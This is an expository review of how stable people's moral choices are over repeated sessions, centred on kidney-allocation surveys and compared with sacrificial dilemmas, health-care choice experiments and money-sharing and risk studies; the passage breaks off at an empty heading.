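| 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.36 | All change, no noise |

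A reliability of 0.67 would be typical for a question about attitudes. Hout and Hastings found a median of 0.66 for 63 attitude questions, compared with 0.92 for factual questions, such as a person's age or education.

Valera gives an example where a low correlation came from real change. Seventy-four adults took a test on family planning before a training course, immediately after it and six months later. Their first two scores correlated at 0.59. An unreliable test could also produce a correlation that low, but Heise's formula put this test's reliability at 0.98, which would mean that nearly all the movement in scores reflected real differences in what people had learned and later retained.

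However, *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability*, a paper on the same model, shows that estimates like these can vary widely between samples, especially when true scores change a lot. In the worked example, if the correlation between the first and last waves had been 0.50 or 0.58 instead of 0.54, the estimated true correlation would have been 0.69 or 0.93 instead of 0.81. Errors of that size are common with 400 respondents, about as many as Keswani and colleagues had. Hout and Hastings even got reliabilities above the theoretical maximum of 1, with around 1.1 for five questions and 10 for another.

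The formula also assumes that errors in different waves are unrelated, that reliability stays the same, and that people's views in wave one affect those in wave three only through wave two. Hout and Hastings suspect that the last assumption failed for employment during the 2007–09 recession, because people without a job in 2008 were probably more likely to be working by 2010 if they had worked in 2006. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* reports that even minor violations of this assumption can bias the results badly. Long (2025) argues in *Reevaluating the Stability of Media Use* that the model's assumptions may make media habits look more stable than they are.

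Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compare two simpler accounts of how people answer. Writing $y_t$ for a person's answer at time $t$ and $v_t$ for whatever influences that person at the time, the accounts are

$$\text{active updating: } y_t = y_{t-1} + v_t \qquad\qquad \text{settled disposition: } y_t = U + v_t$$

Under active updating, each new influence changes the starting point for the next answer, so changes last. Under a settled disposition, people have a fixed baseline, $U$, and return to it after temporary influences pass. Kiley and Vaisey tested both models on 183 questions from the General Social Survey and found that settled dispositions fitted better overall. Most changes in people's answers appeared to be short-lived or measurement error. But a settled baseline needn't be a firm opinion. Someone who has no preference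 between two patients and always picks at random also has a fixed baseline, and their answers will agree about half the time, however long the gap between them.

The assumption that errors in different sessions are unrelated is probably the weakest one in a survey that lasts only two weeks. A bad mood that lasts three days could affect answers in two sessions in a row and be gone by the next, and Heise's formula would treat its effect as a real view that later changed. If people remembered their last answer and repeated it, neighbouring sessions would also look more alike than distant ones. Both problems are less likely in the General Social Survey, because its waves are two years apart.

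## How stable are choices about who gets a kidney over two weeks?

People usually choose the same patient when they see the same pair again. In the kidney studies, they rarely departed from their usual answer on the easiest pairs but did so up to a fifth of the time on harder ones.

### Ten sessions in two weeks

Boerstler and colleagues recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for a second through Prolific, a website where people answer surveys for pay. They accepted only people who had at least 50 earlier submissions, an approval rating of at least 98%, and no previous participation in the team's kidney surveys. Each participant was to complete ten sessions of 60 pairs.

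The first study described patients by four features, each with only three possible values: decades of life gained from the transplant, child dependents, alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis, and serious crimes. The second used five features with finer steps: years of life gained, elderly dependents, years on the waiting list, weekly working hours after the transplant, and weight. In each study, six pairs of patients appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice in the second. Boerstler and colleagues expected nearly everyone to agree on three of these pairs and people to be divided on the other three. Most of the other pairs had random features.

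Each session included two attention checks, which were pairs where one patient would lose years of life (a decade, for example) by having the transplant. If a participant got either wrong, the researchers discarded the session. They also dropped answers that took far longer than average and excluded anyone who had answered fewer than 300 of the 600 questions. That left 19 people in the four-feature study and 52 in the five-feature study, of whom 17 and 29, respectively, had answered every question.

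| Repeated pair | Average response stability, four features | Average response stability, five features |
|---|---|---|
| Expected agreement, pair 1 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Expected agreement, pair 2 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| Expected agreement, pair 3 | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| Expected division, pair 1 | 95.3% | 85.8% |
| Expected division, pair 2 | 93.9% | 86.4% |
| Expected division, pair 3 | 89.7% | 87.9% |

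For each of the easy pairs, more than 99% of answers favored the same patient. In one pair, both patients would gain ten years of life and neither had dependents. But one had waited seven years, was of normal weight and would be able to work 30 hours a week, while the other had waited one year, was morbidly obese and would be able to work 20.

In the hardest pair in the five-feature study, one patient would gain 20 years of life and work 40 hours a week, but was obese. The other would gain 10 years and work 20 hours a week, was underweight, had an elderly dependent and had waited two years longer. Answers split 53% to 47%. If everyone had chosen at random each time, the split would have been similar, but average stability would have been about 60%. It was 86%, so most of the disagreement was between people with different, fairly stable preferences.

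These scores mean that if a designer asks someone about a hard pair only once, the answer will differ from that person's usual one about one time in seven. For an easy pair, this will happen at most one time in a hundred.

Boerstler and colleagues call a pair controversial if less than 75% of the answers go to the same patient. They chose three pairs in each study that they expected to be controversial. Only one qualified in the four-feature study, but all three did in the five-feature study, so the evidence on controversial choices comes from four pairs. The paper reports instability on these pairs as around 10–18% in the abstract and 10–15% in the discussion, while the averages for the individual pairs range from 10% to 14%.

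These averages are not very precise. In the five-feature study, people's scores on a controversial pair had a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, so an average over 52 people is uncertain by about 4 points either way. The differences between 85.8%, 86.4% and 87.9% are smaller than that and could be due to chance. The four-feature study's 89.7% is an average over only 19 people, so it is uncertain by about 7 points if scores were as spread out in that study.

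Individual stability on the controversial pairs ranged from 50%, the lowest possible score, to 100%. Most people in the five-feature study were more than 90% stable across the six pairs combined, but only 5 of the 52 answered every pair the same way each time.

The average of 93% over the six pairs is a better measure of how steady people were than the five in 52 who had a perfect record. Someone who finished the study answered repeated pairs 120 times. A person with completely settled views who slipped at random once in every hundred answers would have only a 30% chance of getting through all 120 without a slip. Slips of the finger were probably uncommon, since a window asked participants to confirm each choice and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time, but a perfect record over 120 answers is still a severe test.

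### Comparing people with a perfectly consistent rule

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted separate models to each of a person's sessions, using logistic regression and random forests, and measured how often the models agreed. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each of which reaches a choice through a series of yes-or-no questions about the patients. The models predicted a choice for every possible pair of patients, 6,561 pairs when patients were described by four features and 5.76 million when they were described by five.

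They made the same comparison between models of different people, and between models of their simulated respondents, who always follow one fixed rule.

| Models compared | Four features: random forest | Four features: logistic | Five features: random forest | Five features: logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different people | 75.2% | 79.9% | 73.4% | 77.7% |
| One person's separate sessions | 80.9% | 84.8% | 79.6% | 82.7% |
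| Consistent rule's separate sessions | 88.3% | 90.3% | 88.6% | 89.3% |

The 80.9% is best compared with the rule's score, not with 100%, because one session provides too little information to predict even a perfectly consistent respondent without error. Boerstler and colleagues applied the rule to the same pairs that each participant had seen, so the models trained on the rule's choices had no more data than those trained on the participant's.

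In the four-feature study, for example, crimes and life gained matter to the rule only if the patients tie on both dependents and drinking. With three possible values for each feature, that happens in about one random pair in nine. A session of 52 random pairs therefore contains about six that provide any information about how the rule uses crimes or life gained. The next session contains a different six, so models fitted to the two sessions will sometimes make different predictions about cases those pairs don't settle, even though the respondent hasn't changed at all.

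With random forests, real participants score about 7 points below the rule with four features and about 9 points below it with five. With logistic regression, the gaps are smaller, at about 6 and 7 points.

Even these shortfalls may be too large, because the rule is fairly easy to learn. In the five-feature study, the rule starts with time on the waiting list, which differs in three out of four random pairs, so a model that learns only about waiting time will get most choices right. A steady person who weighed all five features against one another would probably be harder to learn from 60 answers, and models trained on those answers might agree less than 88% of the time. Agreement between models trained on the rule's answers also varied, from 82.2% to 90.6% with random forests.

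Boerstler and colleagues read the shortfall as evidence that people change the way they decide from one session to the next. Some people may well do so, but a person whose weights stayed the same would also fall short of the rule if they sometimes changed their answers on close calls.

Models of two different people agreed about three quarters of the time, presumably because nearly everyone thinks that gaining more life counts in a patient's favour and a criminal record counts against them. Two models of the same person agreed only about 6 percentage points more often.

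That comparison used models fitted to different amounts of data, though. Boerstler and colleagues fitted the models of different people to all of each person's sessions, usually at least 300 answers, but fitted each of the models they compared for the same person to about 60. Models fitted to more data contain less error and so tend to agree more. If the researchers had compared different people using single sessions, agreement would probably have been lower and the gap wider than 6 points.

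### A larger study with harder choices

Keswani and colleagues set out to study the same question with many more people. They recruited participants through the survey company Qualtrics, paid them $12 an hour and asked them to complete five sessions, with up to three days between sessions. As in the five-feature study, six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, but each patient had eight features. The attention checks included a patient who would gain no life from the transplant and was certain to reject the kidney.

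Of the 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed all their attention checks. Only 404 of these completed at least three sessions, 318 at least four and 132 all five. The results are for the 404, who each saw every repeated pair between six and ten times.

On average, participants departed from their most common answer 6% of the time on the steadiest pair and 20% on the least steady. Answers were steadiest for the two pairs where nearly every feature favored the same patient. Answers to the other four were clearly less stable, including one where the patients were tied on half the features. In that pair, patient A had no convictions and no history of drinking, but was obese and had no dependents. Patient B was of normal weight and had three dependents, but had one drink a day and two convictions for serious crimes.

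These scores are lower than those in the smaller studies. Even the most stable pair was about 94% stable, compared with 99% for Boerstler and colleagues' easy pairs. Fewer repetitions raise scores, and Keswani and colleagues used fewer than the five-feature study, so the number of repetitions can't explain the difference.

The pairs may explain some of it. In the five-feature study's easy pairs, the less popular patient's only advantage, if any, was working ten more hours a week. In one of the larger study's easy pairs, one patient was behind on seven features but would gain 15 years of life, compared with 10 for the other. Someone who cares most about life gained could reasonably choose that patient, or hesitate. The participants may also have differed, since Boerstler and colleagues had used Prolific's approval ratings to select experienced people whose work other researchers had accepted.

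Both papers found that people were less consistent on the pairs that divided the group. The explanation with the most support so far is that pairs that divide people also tend to be ones that many of them find close. Disagreement alone need not make people inconsistent, because two camps with firm and opposite views would split the answers evenly without anyone changing theirs.

Keswani and colleagues also found that models fitted to sessions further apart agreed slightly less. The rank correlation between model stability and the time between sessions was −0.12. (They call this correlation "positive", but the minus sign and the conclusion they draw from it show that this is a slip.) The time between sessions therefore accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the ranks of model stability.

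If people's values had been moving steadily in new directions, we would expect a stronger correlation. Most of the disagreement between sessions seems to come from things that don't build up over time, such as wavering on close calls or error in the models. But the correlation may understate how much people changed. Estimating eight weights from 60 choices introduces a lot of error, which hides any trend, and the sessions were at most days apart. The longest gaps also come only from people who stayed until the end, who may have been steadier than the rest.

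The correlation is statistically significant (p < 0.001). If the test treated every pair of sessions as a separate observation, this is weaker evidence than the p-value suggests, because a participant who completed all five sessions contributes ten pairs that are not independent.

### The people who left, and the people nobody asked

Many people dropped out of these studies. Boerstler and colleagues analysed 63% of the people they recruited for each study. Keswani and colleagues analysed 29% of those who took part, and only 9% had completed all five sessions with valid answers.

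People who come back day after day to answer 60 similar questions are probably more conscientious than people who don't, and they may answer more consistently. If so, the published scores are too high for the public as a whole. For example, if the 30 people missing from the five-feature study would have averaged 75% stability on the controversial pairs, compared with 87% for the 52 who remained, the average for all 82 would have been about 82%. In the larger study, the missing people outnumber those analysed by about five to two, so their answers could change the result much more.

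This matters because an ordinary preference survey asks each person once, so the model also uses answers from people who would not have returned for a third session. Their choices may be less stable, but this is only a guess, since some of them will have left because they were busy or the pay was low. Researchers could check by comparing the early sessions of people who left with the same sessions of people who stayed.

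All the participants were also answering as members of the public, and Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that medical professionals might decide differently. Professionals' choices could be more or less stable. A transplant surgeon might apply a settled policy every time, or might think of complications that a layperson would miss and find more of the pairs hard to decide between.

The choices also had no effect on who got a kidney. Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (*Do we say what we do?*, 2026) point out that researchers can't easily check hypothetical choices about organ allocation against what people really do. They asked 651 people to choose between transplant policies that differed in cost, lives saved and patients' quality of life. Some participants first read a text explaining that people often answer hypothetical questions differently from real ones and urging them to choose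 as if the situation were real. Those who read it were willing to pay less to save lives, but not less to improve patients' quality of life.

A short reminder therefore changed one of the values that the survey measured. Without such a reminder, someone could give the same unrealistic answer in ten repeated surveys, and it would look perfectly stable. The kidney surveys may suffer less from this problem, because Smeele and colleagues asked about money, and people can easily be generous with money they will never have to pay. A respondent choosing between patient A and patient B pays nothing, whether the choice is hypothetical or real. But a person making the choice for real might take longer and worry about different things.

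The last limitation is that the evidence is narrow. Five of the seven researchers on the larger study had also worked on the smaller ones, and both papers used the same format, with two kidney patients side by side and a short list of mostly numerical features. This format may make it easier to be consistent. Someone who decides to go by years of life gained can find the answer on the screen in every session, which wouldn't be possible with a moral question such as whether to break a promise.

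## Are other moral judgements and preferences as unstable?

On the hard pairs in Boerstler and colleagues' five-feature study, people gave their usual answer about 86% of the time, so two answers from the same person would agree between 76% and 86% of the time. To judge whether that is unusually unstable, we need to know how consistently people answer other questions. Most studies of other moral judgements report correlations instead of agreement, and they hold their sessions anywhere from a week to several years apart, so the figures need some converting before we can compare them.

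### One death or five

In their Study 1a, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 288 people, nearly all British, to judge six sacrificial dilemmas twice, 6 to 8 days apart. In one dilemma, a visitor to a chemical plant can press a switch to divert poisonous gas from a room with five workers into a room with one. In another, a surgeon can kill a patient on the operating table and use the organs to save five others.

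Ratings from the two sessions had an average correlation of 0.66. Participants changed 49% of all ratings and reversed 14%, moving them across the midpoint of the seven-point scale. People who reversed a rating moved it by 3.6 points on average. Switching from a slight lean one way to a slight lean the other takes only two points, so many of these people must have given a fairly definite answer at least once.

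In the gas leak dilemma, 20% of ratings crossed the midpoint, compared with 8% in the surgeon dilemma. The surgeon dilemma also had by far the fewest changes of any kind (30%), yet its correlation of 0.61 was below average. Presumably this was because most people firmly opposed killing the patient, so their ratings differed little from one another.

The reversals were spread across many participants rather than concentrated in a few erratic people. About 54% of participants reversed at least one of their six judgements, and about 5% reversed three or more, close to the 60% and 4% expected if everyone had the same 14% chance of reversing each judgement. Among the changes that stayed on one side of the midpoint, only 45% were towards the extreme, so people did not generally become surer of their judgements the second time.

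In this study, another 11% of ratings moved to or from the midpoint, "neither", an option that a kidney survey doesn't offer. If those people had had to choose, and had flipped a coin instead of answering "neither", about half of them would have appeared to reverse their judgement, bringing total reversals to roughly 20%. Two answers to the same dilemma would then agree about 80% of the time, well within the range for the hard kidney pairs.

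### Averages and single answers

According to Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, only one earlier study had directly examined how stable such judgements are. Helzer and colleagues (2017) had people give yes-or-no verdicts on five sacrificial dilemmas, then judge the same dilemmas again at least eight days later. They also found a correlation of 0.66, which Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong say their own result replicates.

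The two figures measure different things, though. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong calculated a correlation for each of six dilemmas, then averaged the correlations. Helzer and colleagues averaged each person's answers over five dilemmas, then correlated the averages. Someone who approves of pressing the switch but not of pushing a man off a bridge, then reverses both verdicts a week later, still has the same average.

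Averages also look steadier because random errors partly cancel out. Suppose that each answer combines a lasting tendency, such as a general willingness to sacrifice one person for five, with an error that is different every time. If single answers correlate at $r$ between sessions, then averages over $k$ answers correlate at

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

Psychologists call this the Spearman–Brown formula. With single answers that correlate at only 0.40, an average over six of them correlates at 0.80.

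The formula assumes that all the questions measure the same tendency. At the other extreme, a person's lasting views on the different dilemmas might be unrelated. Averaging would then shrink the differences between people's lasting views as much as it shrinks the errors, so the correlation wouldn't rise. Helzer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.66, so the correlation for a single verdict would be 0.28 under the first assumption and 0.66 under the second. Their participants' individual verdicts were therefore probably less steady than a correlation of 0.66 suggests.

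The same caution applies to psychologists' questionnaires on moral outlook. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire uses 30 items to give people separate scores for harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite two retests of it, both after about a month. Graham and colleagues found correlations from 0.68 for fairness to 0.82 for purity, while Curry and colleagues found correlations from 0.46 for fairness to 0.75 for purity. Graham and colleagues tested students, whereas Curry and colleagues' participants had an average age of 53, which may or may not explain the gap. Either way, researchers can't assume that a questionnaire's scores will be equally stable in every study.

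Older tests, in the tradition of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, grade how sophisticated a person's moral reasoning is. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite retest correlations of 0.44 for one and 0.72 for another, without giving the intervals. These correlations are even less comparable to the kidney figures, because someone could reach the same verdict both times and get a different grade for the reasoning.

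### Are dilemmas a special case?

Philosophers and psychologists write sacrificial dilemmas to be difficult, so people might waver over them more than over other moral questions. Rehren (2020) expected this in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, a master's thesis from the same project. Rehren compared the 241 people who had completed three sessions of the dilemmas with 127 people who had answered the Moral Foundations Questionnaire three times for Hatemi and colleagues. The correlations below are for single dilemmas and single statements, and the ranges are across the five themes.

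| | Interval | Correlation | Ratings that changed | Ratings that crossed the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, first to second session | 6–8 days | 0.67 | 48% | 14% |
| Dilemmas, second to third session | 6–8 days | 0.74 | 43% | 12% |
| Statements, first to second session | 2.5 years | 0.68–0.73 | 44–51% | 13–20% |
| Statements, second to third session | 1 year | 0.73–0.83 | 34–45% | 10–15% |

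Rehren concluded that dilemmas are not atypical. The figures in each column are close, but the intervals between judgements are very different. People reversed about as many dilemma judgements in a week as they did judgements about general statements in a year or more.

This matters only if people's views on the statements really changed during those years. If every reversal was random error, a retest after a week would have produced just as many, and answers to the dilemmas are as stable as answers to the statements. If some people did change their minds, the statements would have been more stable than the dilemmas over a week. Answers to the statements were more stable over one year than over two and a half, which hints at real change, but answers to the dilemmas were also more stable between the second and third sessions than between the first and second, although the interval was the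 same. Dilemmas could therefore be as stable as general statements, or somewhat less stable. It would not be surprising if people were surer that hurting animals is wrong than that a visitor should press the switch.

### Choices about health care

Health economists often use discrete choice experiments, in which people choose between options that differ on a short list of features. The kidney surveys work the same way. San Miguel, Ryan and Scott (2002), in *Are preferences stable?*, studied this question for health care, and several other teams have given people the same choices twice. Liebe, Meyerhoff and Hartje (2012), in *Test–Retest Reliability of Choice Experiments in Environmental Valuation*, summarise three health studies and add their own study, in which people in central Germany chose between plans for wind farms.

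| Subject of the choice | Options | Interval | Same choice both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment for a knee injury (British students) | 2 | 2 weeks | 86% |
| Social care (British people aged 60 or over) | 2 | 11–60 days | 82% |
| Arthritis medicine (Danish patients) | 2 | 4 months | 76% at the second interview, 87% at the third |
| Wind farms | 3 | 11 months | 59% |

The knee study, by Bryan and colleagues, is the best match for the kidney surveys because both used two options and a two-week gap. Unlike most retests, it also had students answer some of the questions again straight after the first questionnaire, and 86% of those answers matched too. Waiting two weeks therefore made almost no difference. Whatever caused the mismatches was already present within a single sitting, and students changing their minds over the fortnight can't have added many more.

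The 59% for wind farms isn't directly comparable with the figure for knee treatments, because people choosing at random would repeat themselves half the time with two options but only a third of the time with three. Correcting for chance as Cohen's kappa does, and assuming for simplicity that all the options were equally popular, gives about 0.39 for the wind farms and 0.72 for the knee treatments, which is still a large gap. The longer interval may account for some of it, and so may the subject, since most people have probably thought less about the layout of wind farms than about their knees.

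Although two in five choices changed, the group's preferences barely did. When Liebe and colleagues estimated how much people would pay for each feature of a plan, only one feature's value differed significantly the second time. Changes in opposite directions had largely cancelled out.

Group averages can be steady even when circumstances change drastically. Luyten and Kessels (2023), in *Stability of Stated Preferences*, asked people in Flanders which of two vaccination programmes should get public money. This question is about priorities between patients, so it resembles kidney allocation more than a choice of knee treatment does. They ran the survey in December 2019 and again in April 2020, during the first COVID-19 lockdown, and 612 people gave usable answers both times. For this group, the estimated weight of the number of deaths a vaccine would prevent fell by about 30%. The relative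 importance of the other features, such as whether the vaccine might eradicate the disease, did not change significantly. Luyten and Kessels call the changes small given what had happened in between. However, they compared the weights for the whole group and did not report how many people changed their own choices.

Researchers disagree about what this literature shows. Luyten and Kessels say that retests have mostly found stable preferences, while *Stability of willingness-to-pay for coastal management* reports that two-session studies generally find significant differences. Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as stable. Even a trivial shift will be statistically significant if the sample is large enough, and a study with a small sample can miss a substantial shift.

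The timing of the sessions can also hide changes in preferences. *Time-varying risk and time preferences* (2022) describes a study that asked 2,266 people every day how they would allocate money under risk and over time. Their patience and risk aversion changed from day to day, partly in line with the daily change in national COVID-19 hospitalisations, although comparisons between whole waves of the survey suggested stability.

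### Sharing money and taking risks

Economists also study fairness by having people divide real money. For *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018) gave students in Zurich 117 choices between two ways of splitting money with an anonymous partner, then gave them the same choices three months later. They sorted the 160 students they analysed into three types. About half were moderately altruistic and would give up a little money to help their partner. Around 40% were strongly altruistic, and the remaining 10% or so would pay to reduce their partner's money when the partner had more than they did.

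In the second session, 76% of the students were the same type as before, compared with about 42% expected by chance given the sizes of the groups. The types were also more stable than the individual weights underlying them. Bruhin and colleagues estimated how much weight each student put on the partner's money when the student had more than the partner, and when the student had less. *Supplemental Appendix for Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2025) reports correlations between sessions of 0.48 and 0.56 for these two weights. Some of that instability is probably estimation error. In Bruhin and colleagues' tests, each student's own weights predicted how the student would behave in other games no better than the average weights for the student's type.

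Fehr and Charness also describe a Swiss study in which 415 people from the wider population divided money in the same situations in 2017 and again in 2020. About 55% of the choices were identical. The two correlations were 0.46 and 0.43, not much lower than for the Zurich students, even though the interval was twelve times as long. The comparison is loose because the participants and tasks were different, but it fits the idea that people have a fairly settled attitude to sharing, with a lot of random variation in their choices.

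Researchers have retested attitudes to risk far more often. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, pooled 358 measures of risk preference from surveys of 579,114 people. They estimated the reliability of each kind of measure, meaning the share of the differences between people that isn't random error. It was 0.61 when people rated their own willingness to take risks, 0.60 when they reported how often they did risky things, and 0.25 when they chose between gambles or did similar tasks.

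The average for reported behaviour covers a wide range, from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical risks. Smoking is a habit, and few people smoke one month and not the next.

Bagaïni and colleagues found that measures with several items were considerably more reliable than those with one, as the Spearman–Brown formula would predict. Yet most of the gambling tasks had poor reliability even though they combined many choices. Bagaïni and colleagues suggest that such structured tasks may override people's tendencies, and that skill with numbers may affect the results. If nearly everyone responds to a task similarly, even small errors will obscure the differences between people.

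That low figure describes how well the tasks tell people apart, not how often someone would repeat a particular choice. It is therefore less alarming than it might seem for the kidney surveys, which also infer what people value from a series of choices.

### Do moral choices stand out?

The fairest comparison is between the kidney surveys and the knee study. Students made the same choice of knee treatment 86% of the time after two weeks. For hard kidney pairs the corresponding figure is 76% to 86%, but Boerstler and colleagues picked those pairs expecting them to divide people. If we include their three easy pairs, average response stability rises to 93%, and two answers to the same pair would agree 87% to 93% of the time. So kidney choices can look slightly less or slightly more stable than knee choices, depending on which pairs we count. The difficulty of a question seems to affect stability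 much more than whether the question is moral.

These studies give little sign that moral judgements are more stable than tastes, although people commonly think they ought to be. However, none of the studies gave the same people moral and non-moral choices that were equally close, so moral judgements could still be modestly more or less stable than other preferences.

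## Why do people change their answers?

People seem to change their answers mostly when a choice is close for them. Haste appears to explain little, and probably only a minority of changes over a week or two happen because people have reconsidered their views. The evidence from the kidney studies is mostly correlational. Both teams designed some of the repeated pairs to be clear-cut and others to be contested, but neither varied other suspected causes, such as time pressure, tiredness or mood.

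### Haste and overload

If people changed their answers because they were rushing, slower answers should be more consistent. Boerstler and colleagues checked this in their five-feature study. Stability was 93.1% across all answers to the repeated pairs, 93.0% across those that took at least three seconds, and 92.1% across those that took at least nine. The differences weren't statistically significant, though the test was weak because the groups overlapped.

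On the three divisive pairs, people took a median of 8 seconds to give answers that went against their usual choice, compared with 6 seconds for answers that matched it. Keswani and colleagues also found slightly lower stability where people took longer. Hard choices probably take longer and get less consistent answers, since extra time itself seems unlikely to make people less consistent.

Haste could still matter more than these results suggest. Both teams threw out sessions in which someone failed an attention check, so they had removed the most careless answers before they looked for an effect.

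People might also lose track when they have to compare many features at once. There is little evidence for this, partly because each study repeated only six pairs. In Boerstler and colleagues' four-feature study, people were less consistent on pairs that differed in three features than on pairs that differed in four. In the five-feature study, one easy pair and all three divisive pairs differed in all five features, yet stability was 99% for the easy pair and 86% to 88% for the others. In the larger, eight-feature study, the two steadiest pairs differed in all eight features, and two of the less steady ones differed in only four. Stability seems to depend on whether the differences favour the same patient.

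### Close calls

Both teams measured how close a pair was for each person by estimating that person's weights with a Bradley-Terry model and calculating the gap between the two patients' scores. According to the model, someone will choose the higher-scoring patient 62% of the time if the gap is 0.5, 73% if it is 1 and 95% if it is 3. Answers should therefore be more stable when the gap is larger.

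On the divisive pairs in the five-feature study, people with larger gaps gave more stable answers (rank correlation 0.54). The easy pairs showed no such pattern because nearly everyone was perfectly stable on them. Keswani and colleagues found that stability fell with difficulty on all six of their repeated pairs, even after they allowed for response times and for how many features each person seemed to use.

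Each analysis has a weakness that the other mostly avoids. Boerstler and colleagues estimated people's weights from all their answers, including those to the repeated pairs, which made up a fifth of each session in the five-feature study. If someone kept changing their answer to a pair for any reason, the fitted weights would tend to make that pair look close. Keswani and colleagues left the repeated pairs out when they estimated the weights. But a person who often answers at random gets small weights on everything, so all pairs look close for them. Boerstler and colleagues dealt with this by rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size, but Keswani and colleagues' formula doesn't include this step. Since the result appears in both analyses, neither weakness is likely to explain all of it.

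A small gap can mean that a person is indifferent between the two patients. But complete indifference is probably not the main explanation. Someone who flips a coin for all 20 presentations of a pair will score 70% or more only about one time in nine. On each divisive pair in the five-feature study, only eight or nine people scored below 70%. Between 15 and 23 scored 100%, and the other 24 to 32 scored in between. (These counts add up to 55 people for each pair, three more than the 52 in the analysis, so they may be slightly off.) Most of the people who changed their answers therefore seem to have had a leaning that they usually followed.

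### Changes of mind

In Study 1b, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong looked for signs that people were changing their judgements for good reasons. Of the people who had already judged the six sacrificial dilemmas twice, 241 judged them again about a week later.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong first asked whether the changes lasted, as a change made for a reason generally should. People who had changed a rating between the first two sessions had about three times the odds of changing it later, compared with people who had not. For reversals, where a rating crosses the midpoint of the scale, the odds were about five times as high. The researchers concluded that changes did not generally persist.

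These odds ratios don't quite show that, because they compare people who had changed their answers with people who hadn't, rather than measuring the share of changes that people later undid. For reversals, we can estimate that share by combining the odds ratio with the overall rates of 14% and 12%. Roughly a third of the judgements that had reversed once would have reversed again, compared with about 9% of the others.

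If all the reversals had been random, we would expect nearly half to reverse again. Suppose a person's chance of approving of an act never changes. If their first two verdicts differ, "yes, then no" is as likely as "no, then yes", so the third is equally likely to match either one. The expected figure is slightly under half because some ratings would land on "neither". A third reversed again, which is closer to half than to zero, so much of the change looks random. But some of it may have lasted at least another week.

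Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also gave participants three short tests of thinking style. In two, participants reported how willing they were to consider evidence against their own views and how much they enjoyed hard thinking. In the other, they worked on puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. If people were revising their judgements for reasons, more reflective people should have done so more often. None of the tests predicted who would change a rating, but two weakly predicted reversals. People who said they enjoyed hard thinking reversed slightly more often, and people who were good at the puzzles slightly less often.

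Finally, the researchers asked participants whether they had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them with someone between sessions. Almost half had, and 16% of all participants said they had changed their mind about at least one dilemma as a result. This group accounted for 16% to 17% of all changed ratings and 19% of reversals, so they changed their ratings hardly more often than anyone else. Even these figures may overstate the role of reasons, since they include changes to dilemmas the group had not reconsidered. On the other hand, people often don't know why they judge as they do, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge, and some may have changed their minds without noticing.

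Moods and surroundings might also explain changes that don't last. Someone may be tired in one session and drunk in the next, or have other people in the room. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong list experiments in which such things affected moral judgements, but cite contrary results for several of them. Neither they nor the two kidney teams tested this explanation.

### Learning what matters, or getting tired

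Keswani and colleagues suspected that different people change their answers for different reasons. They split their 404 participants at the median on both response stability and model stability, which gave four groups. They then looked at how many features each person's choices seemed to depend on, and whether this changed over the sessions.

They measured this with entropy. If $w_k$ is feature $k$'s share of the total importance in the model for a session, then

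$$\text{entropy} = -\sum_{k=1}^{8} w_k \ln w_k$$

Entropy is 0 if a person decides by one feature alone, and about 2.08 if all eight count equally.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models of separate sessions | People | Features used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Few at first, then fewer as the most important feature gained weight |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | More at first, then fewer as the most important feature gained weight and the next lost it |
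| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Many throughout, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | The most throughout, with weights that moved from feature to feature |

"Stable" means above the median, so someone just below it counts as unstable. The split between stable and unstable models may also partly reflect attendance, because Keswani and colleagues added up the agreement between consecutive sessions. Unless they adjusted for the number of sessions, people who completed only three had fewer scores and were more likely to fall in the unstable half.

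People with stable answers came to rely on fewer features, and Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. One is mental fatigue. After a few hundred pairs, people may save effort by looking only at the feature they care about most, in which case their early answers are a better guide to their values. The other is that their preferences were still forming. People who have never thought about kidney allocation may begin by weighing everything on the screen and gradually work out what matters to them, which would make their later answers the better guide.

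Both explanations predict falling entropy, so the trend doesn't distinguish them. People's own descriptions of their choices slightly favor fatigue. Those who completed all five sessions scored how strongly each feature had influenced them. In the two groups with stable answers, these scores were furthest from the weights their choices implied, apparently because people named more features than they used. People who had concluded that only one or two features mattered would presumably have said so. But the difference between groups was borderline (p = 0.05), and when people ranked the features instead of scoring them, the groups did not differ significantly.

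A better test would be to compare answers within sessions. Fatigue should build up over 60 pairs and ease after a day or two of rest, whereas a newly formed preference should still be present at the start of the next session.

It's harder to explain the 153 people whose answers and models were both unstable. Keswani and colleagues suggest that they may have treated each pair separately, without trying to be consistent, or may have answered more randomly. They also answered faster than the 55 people whose answers were unstable but whose models were stable, so haste may have contributed. The researchers found a correlation of 0.74 between the session number and the total shift in a person's weights, but this is weaker evidence that people kept changing their weights than it seems, because a running total of squared changes can only go up.

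Random answers could also explain why this group seemed to use so many features. If someone decides by one feature but often picks a patient by mistake, a model fitted to 60 of their choices will give some weight to other features to fit the mistakes. Across the whole sample, people with higher entropy were less stable. Keswani and colleagues read this as a sign that complicated ways of deciding contribute to instability, but some of the effect could arise because unstable answers make a person's way of deciding look more complicated.

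### People who revise their views while explaining them

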